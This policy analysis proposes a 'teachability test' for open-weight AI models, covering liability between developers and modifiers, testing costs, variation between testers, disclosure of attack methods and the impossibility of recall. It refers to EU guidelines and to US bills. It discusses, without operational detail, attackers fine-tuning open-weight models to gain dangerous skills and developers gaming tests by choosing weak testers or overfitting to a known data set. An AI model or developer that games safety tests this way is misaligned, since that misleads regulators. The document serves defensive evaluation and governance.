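
A teachability test could help divide responsibility between the original developer and anyone who modifies the model. The developer would be responsible for skills that people can teach within the tested budget, since it should have foreseen them. A modifier who goes beyond that budget would have to test the new model before publishing it. Someone who retrains a model to cause harm would be responsible in either case.

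Suppose a developer's test used 850 hours of specialist time, enough to write 1,700 examples, and the model stayed below the required score. A university then trains the model on 2,000 examples and wants to publish the retrained model to help its students. Because the university has used more examples than the developer tested, it should run the test before publishing. If the model had reached the score with 500 examples, the developer's test would probably have been inadequate, and the developer would bear more responsibility.

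Under the EU's indicative criterion, the university would not become a provider in either case, because the training uses only a few dollars' worth of computing. Modifiers that do become providers generally only have to document their own changes and the data they added. If the model has systemic risk, they also have to assess and reduce its risks.

This division works only if modifiers know what the developer tested. The developer would have to publish the budget and the required score, though not the training data. The EU guidelines already address the same problem with a fallback for modifiers who don't know how much computing was used to train the original model.

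American proposals mostly deal with liability in other ways. The RAISE Act lets large developers argue that someone else is responsible for a harm. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so it seems aimed more at accidents than at deliberate misuse. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another House draft, intended to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Under any of these, a developer's record of fine-tuning tests could help show whether it foresaw the harm.

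### The burden on open research

Critics could object that a teachability rule would make it too expensive to publish model weights. At $100 an hour, the 850 hours of specialist time needed to test one skill would cost $85,000, and testing 20 skills would cost $1.7 million. That is under 1% of the cost of a training run with 10²⁶ operations, but a university laboratory couldn't afford it. The longer margin for open weights would raise the cost further. Losing open-weight models would also matter for safety, because many of the experiments on retraining and safeguards used them.

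A regulator could reduce the burden of testing by paying for one data set per skill and using it to test every model. It could also exempt models clearly weaker than open-weight models already available, since releasing a weaker model adds little risk. With both measures, most university models would never need a full test.

The RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges in New York. The same exemption would be too broad for a teachability rule if it covered publishing models, because an attacker can download a university's model as easily as a company's. A better rule would let researchers train and study models freely and apply the test only when they want to publish the weights of a very capable one.

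### Results that depend on the tester

A skilled team might teach a model something that a weaker team could not, so the same model could pass with one tester and fail with another. Because developers have a reason to prefer the weaker team, they shouldn't have the final word on their own models. SB 1047 required outside auditors, and all three of the December proposals would involve outside testers.

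The rule could also set a minimum effort, such as the number of training settings to try and the number of times to repeat the best one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving test teams incentives to succeed. A regulator could pay a bonus to any team that brings a model to the required score, and have two teams work separately on the most important releases. The model would fail the test even if only one team succeeded, since an attacker could be as good as the better team.

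Using the same data set for every model makes results easier to compare, but developers might build safeguards against that particular set. The regulator should therefore keep it secret and replace part of it each year.

### Disclosure of attack methods

Publishing the results could show attackers which model is easiest to retrain and that a modest data budget is enough. A detailed description of the training would save them even more work. But if the company shares the details with no one, outsiders have to take its word for the result.

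SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers remove information from published documents to protect public safety, as long as they describe what they removed and why. Developers must keep the full version for five years. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers may need to share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

Under a teachability rule, the developer could publish the kind of attacker the test assumed, the budget and whether the model passed, and give the training data and settings only to the regulator. If the model fails and the developer doesn't release it, there is less reason to publish anything. Testers must also protect or delete the models they have trained, because anyone who stole one would have a model with the dangerous skill without having to train it.

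### The impossibility of recall

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they controlled. Any other rule on open weights would have the same limit, so a bad result on a retest would come too late to recall copies that others had already downloaded.

Developers could reduce the problem by offering a new model as a hosted service for several months before publishing its weights. During that time, testers could try new training methods on it, and the developer could still stop the release. Legitimate users would have to wait longer for the weights, and the delay wouldn't help against methods that people invent later.

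Developers in other countries may also keep publishing models that are just as easy to teach. EU rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, while the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. An attacker can use a model that was never offered in either place. If only one country adopts a teachability rule, the rule would therefore prevent little misuse there if the best open-weight models come from elsewhere, as the leading Chinese ones do now. The country could still test those models when they come out, so that its hospitals, laboratories and network operators know which skills attackers are about to gain.
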